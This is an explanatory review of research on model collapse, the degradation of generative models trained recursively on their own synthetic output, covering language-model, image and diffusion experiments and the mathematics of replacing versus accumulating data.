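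Before fine-tuning, OPT-125m had a perplexity of 115 on wikitext2. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered this to 34. When later models trained only on synthetic text, perplexity on the real test articles worsened by 20 to 28 points, to between 54 and 62. The team ran the experiment five times with different random seeds.

Even at a perplexity of 62, a model predicted Wikipedia far better than OPT-125m had before any fine-tuning, so it still learned part of the task from the synthetic text. Real data also helped, because the prompts were real text in every round and the team carried forward the version of each model that did best on held-back real articles. Shumailov and colleagues note that collapse could be more pronounced without this selection.

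In a second version, each round's training data included a random 10% of the original articles, and perplexity worsened only slightly. The team also trained the models for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the original articles.

### From church towers to jackrabbits

The paper's best-known example starts with a passage about who built English church towers before 1360. The supplement to *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* prints the continuations from six of the models:

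| Round | What the model wrote |
| --- | --- |
| 0 (trained on real articles) | Revival architecture, including an 18th-century church "which dates from the late 19th century" |
| 1 | St. Peter's Basilica in Rome and another in Buenos Aires |
| 3 | St. Peter's Basilica as part of the Mormon church, twice in one sentence |
| 5 | A list of languages, from English to Kyrgyz |
| 7 | A fluent but irrelevant interview with *The New York Times* |
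| 9 | Jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails |

The model trained on real articles already got facts wrong, so repeated training did not cause every error in the list. The text also didn't get steadily worse, since round 7 is more coherent than round 5. The example illustrates the damage, but one example isn't enough to measure it.

The team used the first model to score all the text that later models wrote. Over the rounds, more of this text was highly probable according to the first model, but a small and growing share was text that it would almost never have produced. The output therefore became more predictable overall but also contained strange new errors, which an average score can hide.

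Many of the continuations repeated themselves, as small language models' output often does. To check whether repetition caused the collapse, the team reran the experiment with a penalty on repeated text. Perplexity was twice the original level, because the penalty pushed the models into less suitable wording and their successors learned from it. Repetition alone is therefore unlikely to explain the decline. But a strong penalty differs from ordinary sampling, so the check doesn't show how much of the damage came from beam search.

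### Early and late collapse

Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early from late model collapse. In early collapse, the models lose information about the tail of the original distribution. In late collapse, they converge on a distribution that barely resembles the original, often with much less variety.

Early collapse is harder to notice because common cases still look right. The supplement illustrates late collapse with a small image generator trained on handwritten digits. By round 20, its pictures looked like a blend of all the digits.

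The paper names three sources of error that can build up over the rounds:

- **Finite samples.** A limited dataset can miss rare cases by chance. Shumailov and colleagues consider this the main source, and it would disappear with unlimited data.
- **Limited models.** Some models cannot represent the real distribution at all. If the data forms two separate clusters around −4 and 4, a single bell curve fitted to it peaks at 0, where there is almost no data. On its own, this error occurs only in the first round, because a bell curve can fit data from another bell curve perfectly.
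- **Imperfect training.** The training procedure may fail to find the best version of the model, even with unlimited data and a model that could represent it.

The errors can also interact. A more flexible model can match the real distribution more closely, but it can also copy more of the chance patterns in its training sample and pass them on to the next model.

### How a rare case disappears

The first source of error is enough to cause collapse, even with a model that learns its training data perfectly. Suppose a case has probability q, and each round draws M examples. Each draw misses the case with probability 1 − q, so

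P(missing from the sample) = (1 − q)^M

For q = 0.001 and M = 1,000, the chance that the sample misses the case is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, even though such a sample contains one example of it on average. If the sample misses the case, a model that exactly reproduces the sample's frequencies gives it a probability of zero, and no later sample can contain it unless somebody adds real data. Actual language models leave a little probability for sequences they have never seen, but they can't learn from the new data which of those sequences are real.

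A case that survives the first round can still disappear later. If it happens to appear less often in one sample, the next model produces it less often, and the following sample is more likely to miss it. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how fast this happens. For a rare word that appears c times in the original data,

P(lost within k rounds) ≈ exp(−c × g_k), where g_1 = 1 and g_(k+1) = 1 − exp(−g_k)

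This gives:

| Copies in the original data | Lost within 1 round | Within 10 rounds | Within 100 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | almost never | almost never | 14% |

The time it takes to lose a word is roughly proportional to how often it appeared at the start, so text about small groups of people or in less common languages disappears first. Shumailov told Axios (*This is AI's brain on AI*, 2024) that most of the problems would be "experienced by minority data".

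If the process continues long enough, only one word remains. Seddik, Chen and colleagues proved this in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) for a simple language model that predicts the next token from a fixed context. They also showed that each token's chance of being the last one left equals its original probability. If a model initially drew words at the rates found in Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, where "the" makes up about 6% of the text, "the" would have about a 6% chance of being the last word left. But the number of rounds needed grows at least roughly in proportion to the sample size, so nobody will see this happen with a large dataset.

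### How a bell curve narrows

The same thing happens to data without separate categories, such as people's heights. The first bell curve is fitted to M values by calculating their average and their variance, which measures how wide the curve is. Each later curve is fitted to M new values drawn from the curve before it.

Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, so it might seem that the gains and losses should cancel out. For M = 100, the factor is typically between about 0.86 and 1.14. But a rise of 14% followed by a fall of 14% leaves 1.14 × 0.86, or 0.98 of the original variance. That is a loss of about 1% per round. More precisely, the typical variance after k rounds is

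original variance × exp(−k / (M − 1))

With M = 100, the median variance over many runs falls to about 36% of the original after 100 rounds. The mean variance stays at 100% because the distribution becomes much wider in a few runs, which offsets the narrowing in most of the others. In about a quarter of the runs, the final distribution is wider than the original.

The centre of the curve also moves. When M = 100, its first move is typically a tenth of the curve's standard deviation, and later moves have no tendency to return it to the original average. Shumailov and colleagues proved that if the sample size stays the same, the variance eventually falls to zero and the average squared distance from the original distribution grows without limit.

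Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this proof is easy to misunderstand. The unlimited distance comes entirely from the wandering centre, not from lost tails. In any single run, the centre's steps shrink as the curve narrows, and Suresh and colleagues showed that the centre eventually settles. The average distance keeps growing only because, in a few runs, the curve gets very wide and the centre wanders far.

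Larger samples slow both effects. With a million values per round, the typical variance would take about a million rounds to fall as far as it does in 100 rounds with 100 values. The original wikitext2 has about 2.1 million tokens, according to *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025), which used much of the same set-up. This makes it doubtful that chance gaps in the samples caused most of the rise in perplexity within nine rounds. They may still have mattered for rare contexts. As Seddik and colleagues note, a language model has few examples of what follows any particular sequence of words, so it can lose variety there much sooner than the size of the whole dataset suggests.

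### Favouring probable text

Beam search is a more likely explanation for much of the damage, since it discards unlikely text by design. *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (Marchi, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) analysed temperature, a setting that can favour likely text less strongly than beam search does. The program raises each probability to the power of 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature below 1 makes probable outputs more probable and rare ones rarer.

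Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and the rarer one has a probability of 1%. Sampling at a temperature of 0.9 lowers this to about 0.6% in the first round. If each model learns the new proportions exactly and is sampled at the same temperature, the probability falls to about 1 in 140,000 after nine rounds. This happens even with unlimited samples, because the temperature itself removes the rare answer. Marchi and colleagues proved that any temperature below 1 eventually leaves only a small set of outputs, while one above 1 makes a large set of outputs equally likely. Adding enough outside data in every round can prevent either outcome.

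Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, tested the effect of this choice directly. They ran a similar nine-round experiment on the same Wikipedia articles with two small models, GPT-2 and the newer SmolLM2, and changed only how the models picked their words. The numbers are perplexities on real test articles:

| How the model picked words | GPT-2, start | GPT-2, round 9 | SmolLM2, start | SmolLM2, round 9 |
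| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five-way beam search | 29.25 | 78.06 | 13.36 | 88.90 |
| Sampling from the 50 most probable tokens | 29.31 | 48.36 | 13.36 | 19.01 |
| Sampling at temperature 0.9 | 29.23 | 44.55 | 13.36 | 23.70 |
| Plain sampling | 29.29 | 58.64 | 13.36 | 14.76 |

Plain sampling almost eliminated the decline for SmolLM2, with no real text added to the training data except as prompts. GPT-2's perplexity still doubled, and its later text was varied but hardly resembled human writing. On a 100-point scale of similarity to human text, GPT-2's output fell from 90 to 7, while SmolLM2's fell only from 91 to 84. One plausible explanation is that sampling from a weak model brings out its mistakes, which the next model then learns, while a better model makes fewer mistakes.

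Drayson and colleagues call the collapse with beam search unrealistic because developers seldom use beam search for open-ended writing, so they left it out of their later experiments. The *Nature* paper gives no particular reason for choosing it. However, developers often use low temperatures or restrict a model to its most probable tokens, and both methods made SmolLM2 deteriorate faster than plain sampling did.

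### A small model and discarded articles

Shumailov and colleagues anticipated the objection that OPT-125m is too small. They write that they could easily repeat the experiments with larger models trained from scratch, but the cost and carbon emissions would be too high. Even their small experiments took weeks to run. They also argue that fine-tuning is the most common way to train a language model and should keep each model close to the pretrained one, so one might expect only moderate changes. This is a fair reason to take the decline seriously, but it doesn't show that a much larger model would decline at the same rate. SmolLM2's results suggest that the rate depends on the model.

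Schaeffer and colleagues object more strongly to the way the experiment discarded data. Each round replaced all or 90% of the real articles and kept the dataset the same size. Developers usually add new text to what they already have. Meta's Llama models, for example, went from 1.4 trillion training tokens to 2 trillion and then 15 trillion. *Comments on Shumailov et al*, a critique on Schaeffer's website, reports that the bell curve does not collapse if each round keeps all the earlier data. A simulation of this in the *Nature* paper's supplement had already shown much less drift.

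Shumailov and colleagues partly agree with their critics. They warn against "indiscriminate" use of synthetic data and recommend preserving access to the original data, which their own run with 10% of the real articles suggests could help a lot. They mostly worry that developers will no longer be able to tell which new text people wrote. The experiment is good evidence that a model can deteriorate quickly when its predecessor's most probable text replaces nearly all the real text. It provides little evidence about whether, or how fast, a large model would deteriorate if its developers added some synthetic text to a growing real dataset.

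The dispute is also partly about how to define model collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. They also examined a graph in the 2023 preprint of the *Nature* paper, where perplexity rises and then falls back to 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. The published loss of 20 to 28 points would be a larger increase, of at least 59%, perhaps because it describes the peak. The models collapsed if any lasting loss of accuracy counts as collapse, but not if the error has to keep growing without limit.

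### Three ways to retrain an image generator

Image generators make it possible to test the loop without fine-tuning, because researchers can afford to train small ones from scratch each round. Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, first released in 2023, did this with two kinds of generator, one for faces and one for handwritten digits. They measured quality, meaning how realistic the pictures were, separately from variety, meaning how much of the range of real pictures they covered. They compared three sources of training data:

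| Training data after the first round | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Only generated pictures | Quality and variety both fell |
| The original real pictures plus generated ones | Both fell, but more slowly |
| New real pictures each round plus generated ones | With enough new pictures, neither kept falling |

With only generated pictures, the faces developed a cross-hatched pattern that grew stronger each round. By round 10, the digits were illegible.

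The researchers then adjusted the generators to favour typical pictures, as developers often do to improve quality. The faces stayed realistic, but within five rounds they became noticeably more alike, a change that someone checking them one at a time would have missed. Choosing the best-looking output for the next round can therefore speed up the loss of variety.

Keeping the original pictures slowed the decline but did not stop it. In the experiment with faces, the pool of generated pictures grew every round, so real pictures made up a shrinking share of the training data. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the distance from real pictures roughly doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues counted this as degradation, while other researchers took the same graph as evidence that collapse had not occurred. *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative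 Model Training* (2024) supports a middle position with a proof that a loop with fixed real data need not collapse if the share of generated data is low enough. In *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024), some of the researchers behind the original experiment also treat levelling off as a milder outcome than unlimited decline. They introduce a training method that they say can prevent both without new real data.

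Adding new real pictures had the most reliable effect. The results settled at a level that depended on how much real and generated data each round used, and after a few rounds the quality of the first generator no longer mattered. In a simulation with bell curves, a modest amount of synthetic data helped because it carried over information from real data that earlier models had seen, but too much cancelled the benefit. The safe amount, relative to the real data, was higher when real data was scarce and lower when the generator favoured typical outputs. A hospital with 200 scans might therefore gain more from synthetic data than one with 200,000, though it is unclear how well results from bell curves apply to medical images.

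### How fresh data dilutes old errors

In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026) calculated how much difference new real data makes for diffusion models, which create a picture by gradually removing random noise. In each round of training, a share α of the data is new and real, and the rest comes from the current model, with no labels to distinguish the two.

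If half the data is real, the mixture differs from the real distribution only half as much as the model's own output does. Khelifa and colleagues measure error by the square of this difference, so mixing in real data cuts the old error to a quarter. Training then adds some new error, and the next round dilutes that as well. An error made m rounds earlier therefore shrinks by a factor of

(1 − α)^(2m)

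With 10% new data, about 35% of an error remains after five rounds. With 50%, only about 0.1% remains.

If every round added the same error, these factors would add up to about 5.3 times one round's error with 10% new data, and 1.3 times with 50%. But the theorem covers only training errors that shrink quickly enough over the rounds. Khelifa and colleagues prove that when the errors persist, the gap between the model and reality cannot disappear, however many rounds follow.

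The researchers also trained diffusion models for 20 rounds on artificial data with five clusters. With 10% new data, the clusters gradually dissolved. With 50%, they spread out but remained recognisable, and with 90% they stayed stable. Small pictures of clothing gave similar results. With 10% new data, the points scattered more widely over the rounds, whereas the bell curve shrinks towards its centre, so a test that measures only reduced variety could miss this kind of collapse.

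The calculation works only if each round's training error is small, and the number of examples needed to keep it small can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions in the data. Khelifa and colleagues expect real images to need fewer examples, because their pixels follow regular patterns. No one yet knows whether the models eventually settle on a stable distribution, or how far that distribution would be from the real one.

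## The Stanford experiments that kept the original data

In the *Nature* experiment, each round discarded all or most of the real articles, whereas developers usually keep the data they have. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), a team based mainly at Stanford University, tested how much this matters by running the training loop in two ways. With replacement, each new model trained only on the previous model's output, while with accumulation it trained on the original data plus the output of every model so far. The team defined collapse as a notable increase, over the rounds, in the models' error on original data held back from training. A series of models avoided collapse if that error stayed within a bound.

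### Stories, molecules and faces

For the language experiments, the team trained a GPT-2 model with 9 million parameters and Llama 2 models with 12, 42 and 125 million. The original data was TinyStories, about 470 million tokens of short stories at a kindergarten reading level. The team usually trained each model for one pass over its dataset, then used it to generate a new dataset as large as the original. Every model started from random parameters, so only the text passed from one model to the next.

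The table gives the loss on original stories that the models had not trained on. The round 1 model was trained on the original stories alone. A dash marks a missing result.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 4, accumulation | Round 4, replacement | Round 10, replacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, 9 million | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same, writing at temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
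| The same, with a fifth of the stories | 2.56 | 2.28 | 3.21 | 3.72 |
| The same fifth, read three times | 1.99 | 1.87 | 2.62 | – |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 | – |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 | – |
| Llama 2, 125 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | – |

Every model got worse with replacement and slightly better with accumulation. In the first row, perplexity rose from 6.2 to 18.4 over ten rounds of replacement, but fell to 5.7 after four rounds of accumulation. By round 8 of replacement, the largest model was writing words that don't exist, such as "possibilitant". A low temperature made replacement far more damaging but hardly affected accumulation.

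A model that accumulates data also trains on more of it, four times as much by round 4, and this alone might explain the difference. To test this, the team ran a control in which the dataset grew at the same pace but came entirely from the latest model. The GPT-2 model's loss still rose, from 1.82 to 2.18, though less than with a dataset of constant size. The amount of text therefore explains only part of the benefit of accumulation. The control left out both the original stories and the early synthetic ones, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

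The loss probably fell with accumulation because the models trained for longer, so the fall does not show that the synthetic stories were good training data. Repeating the original stories would have been a better use of the extra training time. With a fifth of the stories, training on that original fifth three times gave a loss of 1.99, while training once on four accumulated datasets gave 2.28 and took more computing.

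TinyStories is itself synthetic, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote it. The experiment therefore shows that keeping the original dataset helps even when models wrote it, but it is weaker evidence about human text. Simple stories for small children contain few rare words and facts, so there was less to lose than in a crawl of the web.

The team repeated the comparison with a diffusion model that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of drug-like molecules, starting from 40,000 known shapes. With replacement, the loss jumped in the first round of training on synthetic shapes and then changed little, while with accumulation it stayed roughly constant over eight rounds.

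The results for faces were less reassuring. The team used a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress each picture into a short list of numbers and rebuild it, and can then generate new pictures from random numbers. They trained it on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. With replacement, it ended up producing a single face. With accumulation, the error rose much more slowly but kept rising. The generated faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but glasses and accessories largely disappeared. The model could still rebuild a real photograph of someone wearing glasses, but it rarely included glasses when it generated a new face, so the next model had fewer examples to learn from.

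Gerstgrasser and colleagues also discuss earlier experiments by Gonzalo Martínez and colleagues, in which a different image generator deteriorated quickly even though the images from earlier rounds were kept. This seems to have happened only when each round added twice as many generated images as the whole collection already contained. After two such rounds, the original images made up a ninth of the data, compared with a third when each round adds as many images as the original set contained.

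### Why old data dilutes new noise

The experiments covered only a few rounds, so the argument that the error stays bounded in the long run is mathematical. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove it for linear regression, one of the simplest kinds of model that learn from labelled examples.

Each example has d inputs, which are independent draws from a standard bell curve. Its label is a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise with variance σ². The model has to learn the d weights from T examples, and it chooses the weights that give the smallest total squared error. Because of the noise, the learned weights w₁ miss the true weights w by a random amount e₁:

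w₁ = w + e₁, where the average squared size of e₁ is σ²d / (T − d − 1)

This is also the model's test error, excluding the unpredictable noise in the test labels. The error increases with label noise and the number of weights to learn, and decreases with the number of examples.

In round 2, the first model labels the same inputs, and the program adds new noise with the same variance. With replacement, the second model sees only these labels, so it learns w₁ plus a new error, e₂. After n rounds, the total error is e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ. These errors are independent and average zero, so their squared sizes simply add up:

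test error with replacement = n × σ²d / (T − d − 1)

With accumulation, the model in round n trains on n batches of labels at once. The inputs are the same in every batch, so the result is the average of the weights that the model would learn from each batch separately. The first n − 1 batches together give the previous model's weights, wₙ₋₁. The new batch alone would give wₙ₋₁ + eₙ. The average is

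wₙ = [(n − 1) × wₙ₋₁ + (wₙ₋₁ + eₙ)] / n = wₙ₋₁ + eₙ / n

The new noise makes up only 1/n of the total because the older batches dilute it. Squaring turns 1/n into 1/n², so

test error with accumulation = (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × σ²d / (T − d − 1)

The sum in brackets approaches π²/6, or about 1.645, without exceeding it. The error is therefore never more than 64.5% above the first model's, however many rounds there are.

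The control with equally large but purely synthetic datasets falls in between. Its dataset in round n contains n batches with independent noise, so the round adds only 1/n of the squared error that a single batch would. The factor is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which grows slowly but without limit.

For σ² = 1, d = 100 and T = 1,101, the first model's error is 100 / 1,000, or 0.1, and later errors are:

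| Round | Replacement | Equally large, purely synthetic | Accumulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.293 | 0.155 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.519 | 0.163 |
| Limit | none | none | 0.164 |

In this setting, accumulating data makes synthetic labels nearly harmless, but they don't improve the model. The error is 0.155 after ten rounds, up from 0.1 for the first model, so a developer would do better to stop after round 1. Ten batches of real labels would have reduced the error to 0.01.

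*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* assumes the same inputs in every round and proves a result about the average error over many runs. Later work extends this result. *Context Collapse* (2026) allows new inputs each round and proves that the error stays bounded with probability one, so the guarantee applies to individual runs rather than only to the average over many. For a related estimation problem, *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) shows that when data accumulates, the error eventually rises every round but approaches a limit of at most 1 + π²/6, or about 2.6, times the first model's error.

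### Errors that old data does not dilute enough

The bound of π²/6 holds because each round's noise is as likely to push a weight up as down. A systematic error would have no such bound. If every round of training also shifted a weight by the same small amount b, round n would add b/n, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. Accumulation would still slow this drift a lot, since the total shift after 1,000 rounds would be about 7.5b instead of 1,000b.

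*Collapse or Thrive* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from kernel density estimation, one of the methods in the *Nature* paper. This method places a small bump of probability on every data point and adds up the bumps. To generate a new value, a program picks an existing data point at random and shifts it slightly, so the new values are always a little more spread out than the data they came from. If the bumps keep the same width, the error grows without limit even with accumulation, though very slowly. If the bumps get narrower as the dataset grows, as statisticians normally set them, the spread stays finite.

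A systematic error of this kind may be why the face model kept getting worse, since variational autoencoders tend to produce blurred pictures. Generating text at a low temperature also introduces a systematic error, because it favours common words in every round. Accumulation worked well on TinyStories despite this error, but four rounds are too few to reveal a slow drift towards common words.

### Keeping everything but training on a sample

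Accumulating data takes more and more compute, because the hundredth model trains on a hundred times as much data as the first. Kazdan and colleagues therefore tested a compromise, keeping all the data but training each model on a random sample of it of fixed size. If every round adds as much data as the original set contained, the sample is about 10% original data after ten rounds and 1% after a hundred.

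They compared this fixed-size sample with replacement and full accumulation in five settings: bell curves, kernel density estimation, linear regression, pretraining on TinyStories, and fine-tuning Google's Gemma 2 models to follow instructions. In all five, the error with the fixed-size sample was higher than with full accumulation but lower than with replacement. The error usually levelled off with the fixed-size sample, whereas it usually kept growing with replacement.

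The reason is the same as in the regression case. Sampling adds extra noise, but each new model's output still makes up only 1/n of the collection, and later samples come mostly from older data. When the models estimate the centre of a bell curve, the squared error levels off at about 2.9 times the first model's, compared with 1.6 times with full accumulation.

Kazdan and colleagues also derived how much of a bell curve's variance remains when new data is added to the old. With 100 values per round, the variance settles at an average of 98.4% of the original. When new data replaces the old instead, the variance is typically 36% of the original after 100 rounds.

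Another experiment tested whether the number of real examples or their share of the training data matters more. The team fine-tuned a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters on many mixtures of real and synthetic conversations. Both mattered, but the number of real examples explained more of the variation in loss. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding some synthetic ones reduced the loss, and around 1,000 synthetic examples worked best. With more real examples than that, adding synthetic ones nearly always made the model worse. Some purely real datasets beat mixtures with ten times as many real examples. The team trained these models for only one round, so the harm was not model collapse in the sense of a decline over rounds. A developer can avoid collapse and still get a worse model than one trained on the real data alone.

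### When accumulation protects a model, and when it fails

Linear regression and bell curves are very simple models. In 2025, Barzilai and Shamir's *When Models Don't Collapse* gave conditions under which accumulation protects a much wider range of models. The paper studied maximum likelihood, which means choosing the model that makes the training data most probable. Language models learn to predict text in roughly this way.

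Their main condition is smoothness, meaning that a small change in the model's parameters changes the probabilities it assigns only slightly and in a regular way. The possible models must also agree on which outcomes are possible, and the data must contain information about every parameter. If each round adds n examples and n is large enough, with high probability the error in the parameters is at most about 1/√n, multiplied by a factor that doesn't depend on the number of rounds. The required n grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of rounds. The guarantee holds even as the share of real data approaches zero.

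They also constructed a case where accumulation fails in the second round. The real values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each possible model has a setting, α, from 0 to 1/4, and the model is exactly right at α = 0. Raising α moves a little probability from values just below 1 to values between 2 and 3. Half of the moved probability goes into a narrow spike, which can be anywhere in that range and gets narrower as α rises.

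1. The first model trains on n real values. The best fit sets α to half the gap between the largest value and 1, which is about 1/(2n). With n = 1,000, the model is almost perfect.
2. This model produces a value between 2 and 3 about once in 4,000 draws. There is roughly a one-in-five chance that at least one of its 1,000 generated values falls there.
3. If one does, the second model can put its spike on that value. A narrow enough spike makes this one value so probable that it outweighs a worse fit to all the others, so the best fit has a high α.

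The second model then assigns up to an eighth of its probability to values that never occur in reality, although half of its training data is real. More data does not help, because the researchers can make the spike narrower as the sample grows. In a second construction, the possible models are the same for every sample size. Collapse then takes more rounds with more data, but the number of rounds can grow extremely slowly.

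Barzilai and Shamir call these cases artificial and doubt that anything similar could happen without such abrupt changes. They think neural networks mostly meet the theorem's conditions, at least approximately. But the theorem also assumes that one of the possible models matches reality exactly and that every generated example is sampled from the current model without adjustment. No language model matches human writing exactly, and developers often adjust its word probabilities when generating text. The mismatch and the adjustments can both introduce systematic errors, which the theorem doesn't cover.

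### One outside data point per round

A 2026 result sounds much stronger. Fariba Jangjoo, Matteo Marsili, Yasser Roudi and a colleague reported in *Physical Review Letters* that a single data point from outside the loop can prevent collapse, even with replacement. King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) adds that this works even if there is infinitely more model-generated data.

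The result concerns exponential families, a class of statistical models that a few averages of the data determine completely. Bell curves are one example, since the average and variance are enough to draw one. Coin tosses are another, since they depend only on the chance of heads. Suppose a program estimates this chance from 1,000 real tosses, simulates 1,000 new tosses at the estimated rate, makes a new estimate from those, and so on. Eventually a round of simulated tosses comes up all heads or all tails, and the estimated chance of heads then stays at 1 or 0 for good, just as a word that drops out of the training text can't return. A bell curve likewise stops changing once its variance reaches zero.

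Adding one real toss in every round solves this problem. If the program's estimate is that the coin always lands tails, a real toss will eventually land heads, and the next simulation can include heads again. Marsili and his colleagues show that combining the data with a prior estimate also works, as does penalising extreme parameters, according to Foffano's *Lost in Retraining*, an article from the physics institute where Marsili works.

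An estimate that escapes the trap can still be inaccurate. If the coin is fair and each round uses 1,000 simulated tosses and one real toss, then after many rounds the estimated chance of heads is about equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The problem is worse for rare outcomes. If the true chance of heads is instead 1 in 1,000, heads will be missing from about 99% of the later training sets, compared with 37% of sets of 1,000 real tosses.

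So the result does not show that one document would protect a language model. The program has only one number to learn, and a single real toss gives it some information about that number. A language model has to learn what comes next in an enormous number of contexts, somewhat as if it had a separate coin for each one. A real document about beekeeping may preserve some facts about bees from one round to the next, but it contains no information about Kyrgyz grammar. To protect each context even as weakly as the coin, every round would need real text that covers all of them.

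The proof also does not cover large language models. The team found similar behaviour in restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple kind of neural network, and King's College London says the researchers hope to test larger and more complex models.

### How fast the real share may shrink

The coin example replaces old data with new real data, while the Stanford experiments keep the old data and add only synthetic data. Developers who collect text from the web keep some old data and add some new real data, but they often can't tell which new text is real. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026), released in November, analyses this case for bell curves in any number of dimensions. Each round adds a mix of real values and values from the current model, and the next model trains on all the data so far, without labels showing which values are real.

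They prove that the model converges on the real distribution exactly when this sum grows without limit over the rounds:

sum of (real share of the new batch × new batch's share of all the data)

If all batches are the same size, the second factor is about 1/t in round t. With a constant real share of 1%, the sum is 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit, so even 1% is enough. The same series allows systematic errors to grow, but here it helps the model.

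The real share can even fall towards zero if it shrinks slowly enough. A share of 1/ln t is sufficient, and would still be about 11% in round 10,000. A share of 1/√t, which would be down to 1% by then, shrinks too fast, so the error never disappears, although it doesn't grow without limit.

Convergence can be far too slow to matter in practice, however. If synthetic values make up less than half of each batch, the error shrinks at the same rate as with purely real data. Above half, it shrinks more slowly:

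| Synthetic share of each new batch | Total data needed to halve the squared error |
| --- | --- |
| Under 50% | 2 times as much |
| 75% | 4 times as much |
| 90% | 32 times as much |
| 99% | about 10¹⁵ times as much |

In a simulation that started with 20 real values and added 10 values per round, the error initially rose by 25% when 90% of each batch was synthetic, and by 62% when 99% was. Training only on the real values would be much more precise if they could be recognised. With a million values, 90% to 95% of them synthetic, training on the whole mixture would be only as precise as training on about a thousandth of the real values in it.

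*Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that small, fixed shares of real data are not enough to stop collapse. This seems to contradict Turgeman and Tirer, but much of the disagreement may be about how many rounds are considered and whether old data is kept. Their guarantee requires keeping all the data from earlier rounds and applies after infinitely many rounds. With 1% real data, the improvement would be too slow to matter in practice.

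Turgeman and Tirer also trained small diffusion models on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs. When the new data included real photographs, in any share they tested, every later round produced better pictures than the first model. Without new real photographs, the pictures never became better than the first model's, but they did not get worse without limit. When most of the new pictures were synthetic, the improvement eventually stopped, which the theory does not predict. They suggest that their simple model and training method may be responsible.

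Adding new real data in every round does not always preserve rare cases, either. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) gave each model a fixed number of new real pictures of clothing and filled the rest of the training set with the previous model's output. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. This can happen when noise in the generated data makes the classifier mistake other items for bags, while the typical features of real bags fade.

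## The Meta analysis of small shares of synthetic data

The Stanford experiments tracked a model's error over many rounds. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2025), Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues from Meta and several universities studied a single round in which a fixed share of the training data comes from a slightly wrong source. They proved for simple regression models that adding more of this mixture eventually stops helping, which they call strong model collapse. Their example of a harmful share was 1% in the paper's first version (2024), and they later lowered it to 1 in 1,000. In their theory, any constant share above zero does some harm, but a small share does very little.

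### Why more data stops helping

The setting is linear regression with d inputs per example, as in the Stanford proof. Real labels follow the true weights, w₁, and synthetic labels follow slightly different weights, w₂. Both contain random noise with variance σ².

The mismatch between the two rules is δ = w₂ − w₁. Dohmatob and colleagues treat δ as random with mean zero and describe its spread with a matrix Δ. The sum of the diagonal entries of Δ, written tr Δ, is the average squared size of the mismatch. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, tr Δ is also the average squared difference between the two rules' outputs for the same input.

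Suppose a share p of the examples is synthetic, and the training program treats all examples alike. With abundant data the noise averages out, and the weights that fit the mixture best lie between the two rules:

w = (1 − p) × w₁ + p × w₂ = w₁ + p × δ

The model is off by p × δ, so its squared error on real data averages p² × tr Δ. Adding more of the same mixture only brings the model closer to these wrong weights. With a limited number of examples, n, the ordinary error from noisy labels comes on top:

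test error ≈ σ² × d / n + p² × tr Δ

The first term shrinks as n grows, while the second, the error floor, stays the same. The full formula has another, smaller term, because mixing two rules also acts like extra noise.

Dohmatob and colleagues count any training data that deviates from the test distribution as synthetic, so labels from a poorly instructed person would create the same kind of floor, while labels from a perfect generator would create none. This makes it less surprising that one round of pretraining on partly rewritten web pages did no harm in Kang and colleagues' experiments. Their unfiltered web text also differed from the test texts, so the rewrites didn't necessarily increase the mismatch.

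### When the floor starts to matter

In a simple case, the inputs are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, the noise has variance 1, and tr Δ = 1, so the synthetic rule's errors are as large as the noise. With 1% synthetic data, the floor is 0.01² × 1 = 0.0001. The ordinary error, d/n, falls below this floor only when there are more than 10,000 examples per input, or more than a million examples for a model with 100 inputs. With 10% synthetic data, the floor is 0.01 and the threshold is 100 examples per input. With the paper's share of 1 in 1,000, the threshold is a million examples per input.

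The table gives the test error from the full formula:

| Examples per input | All real | 1% synthetic | 10% synthetic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.021 |
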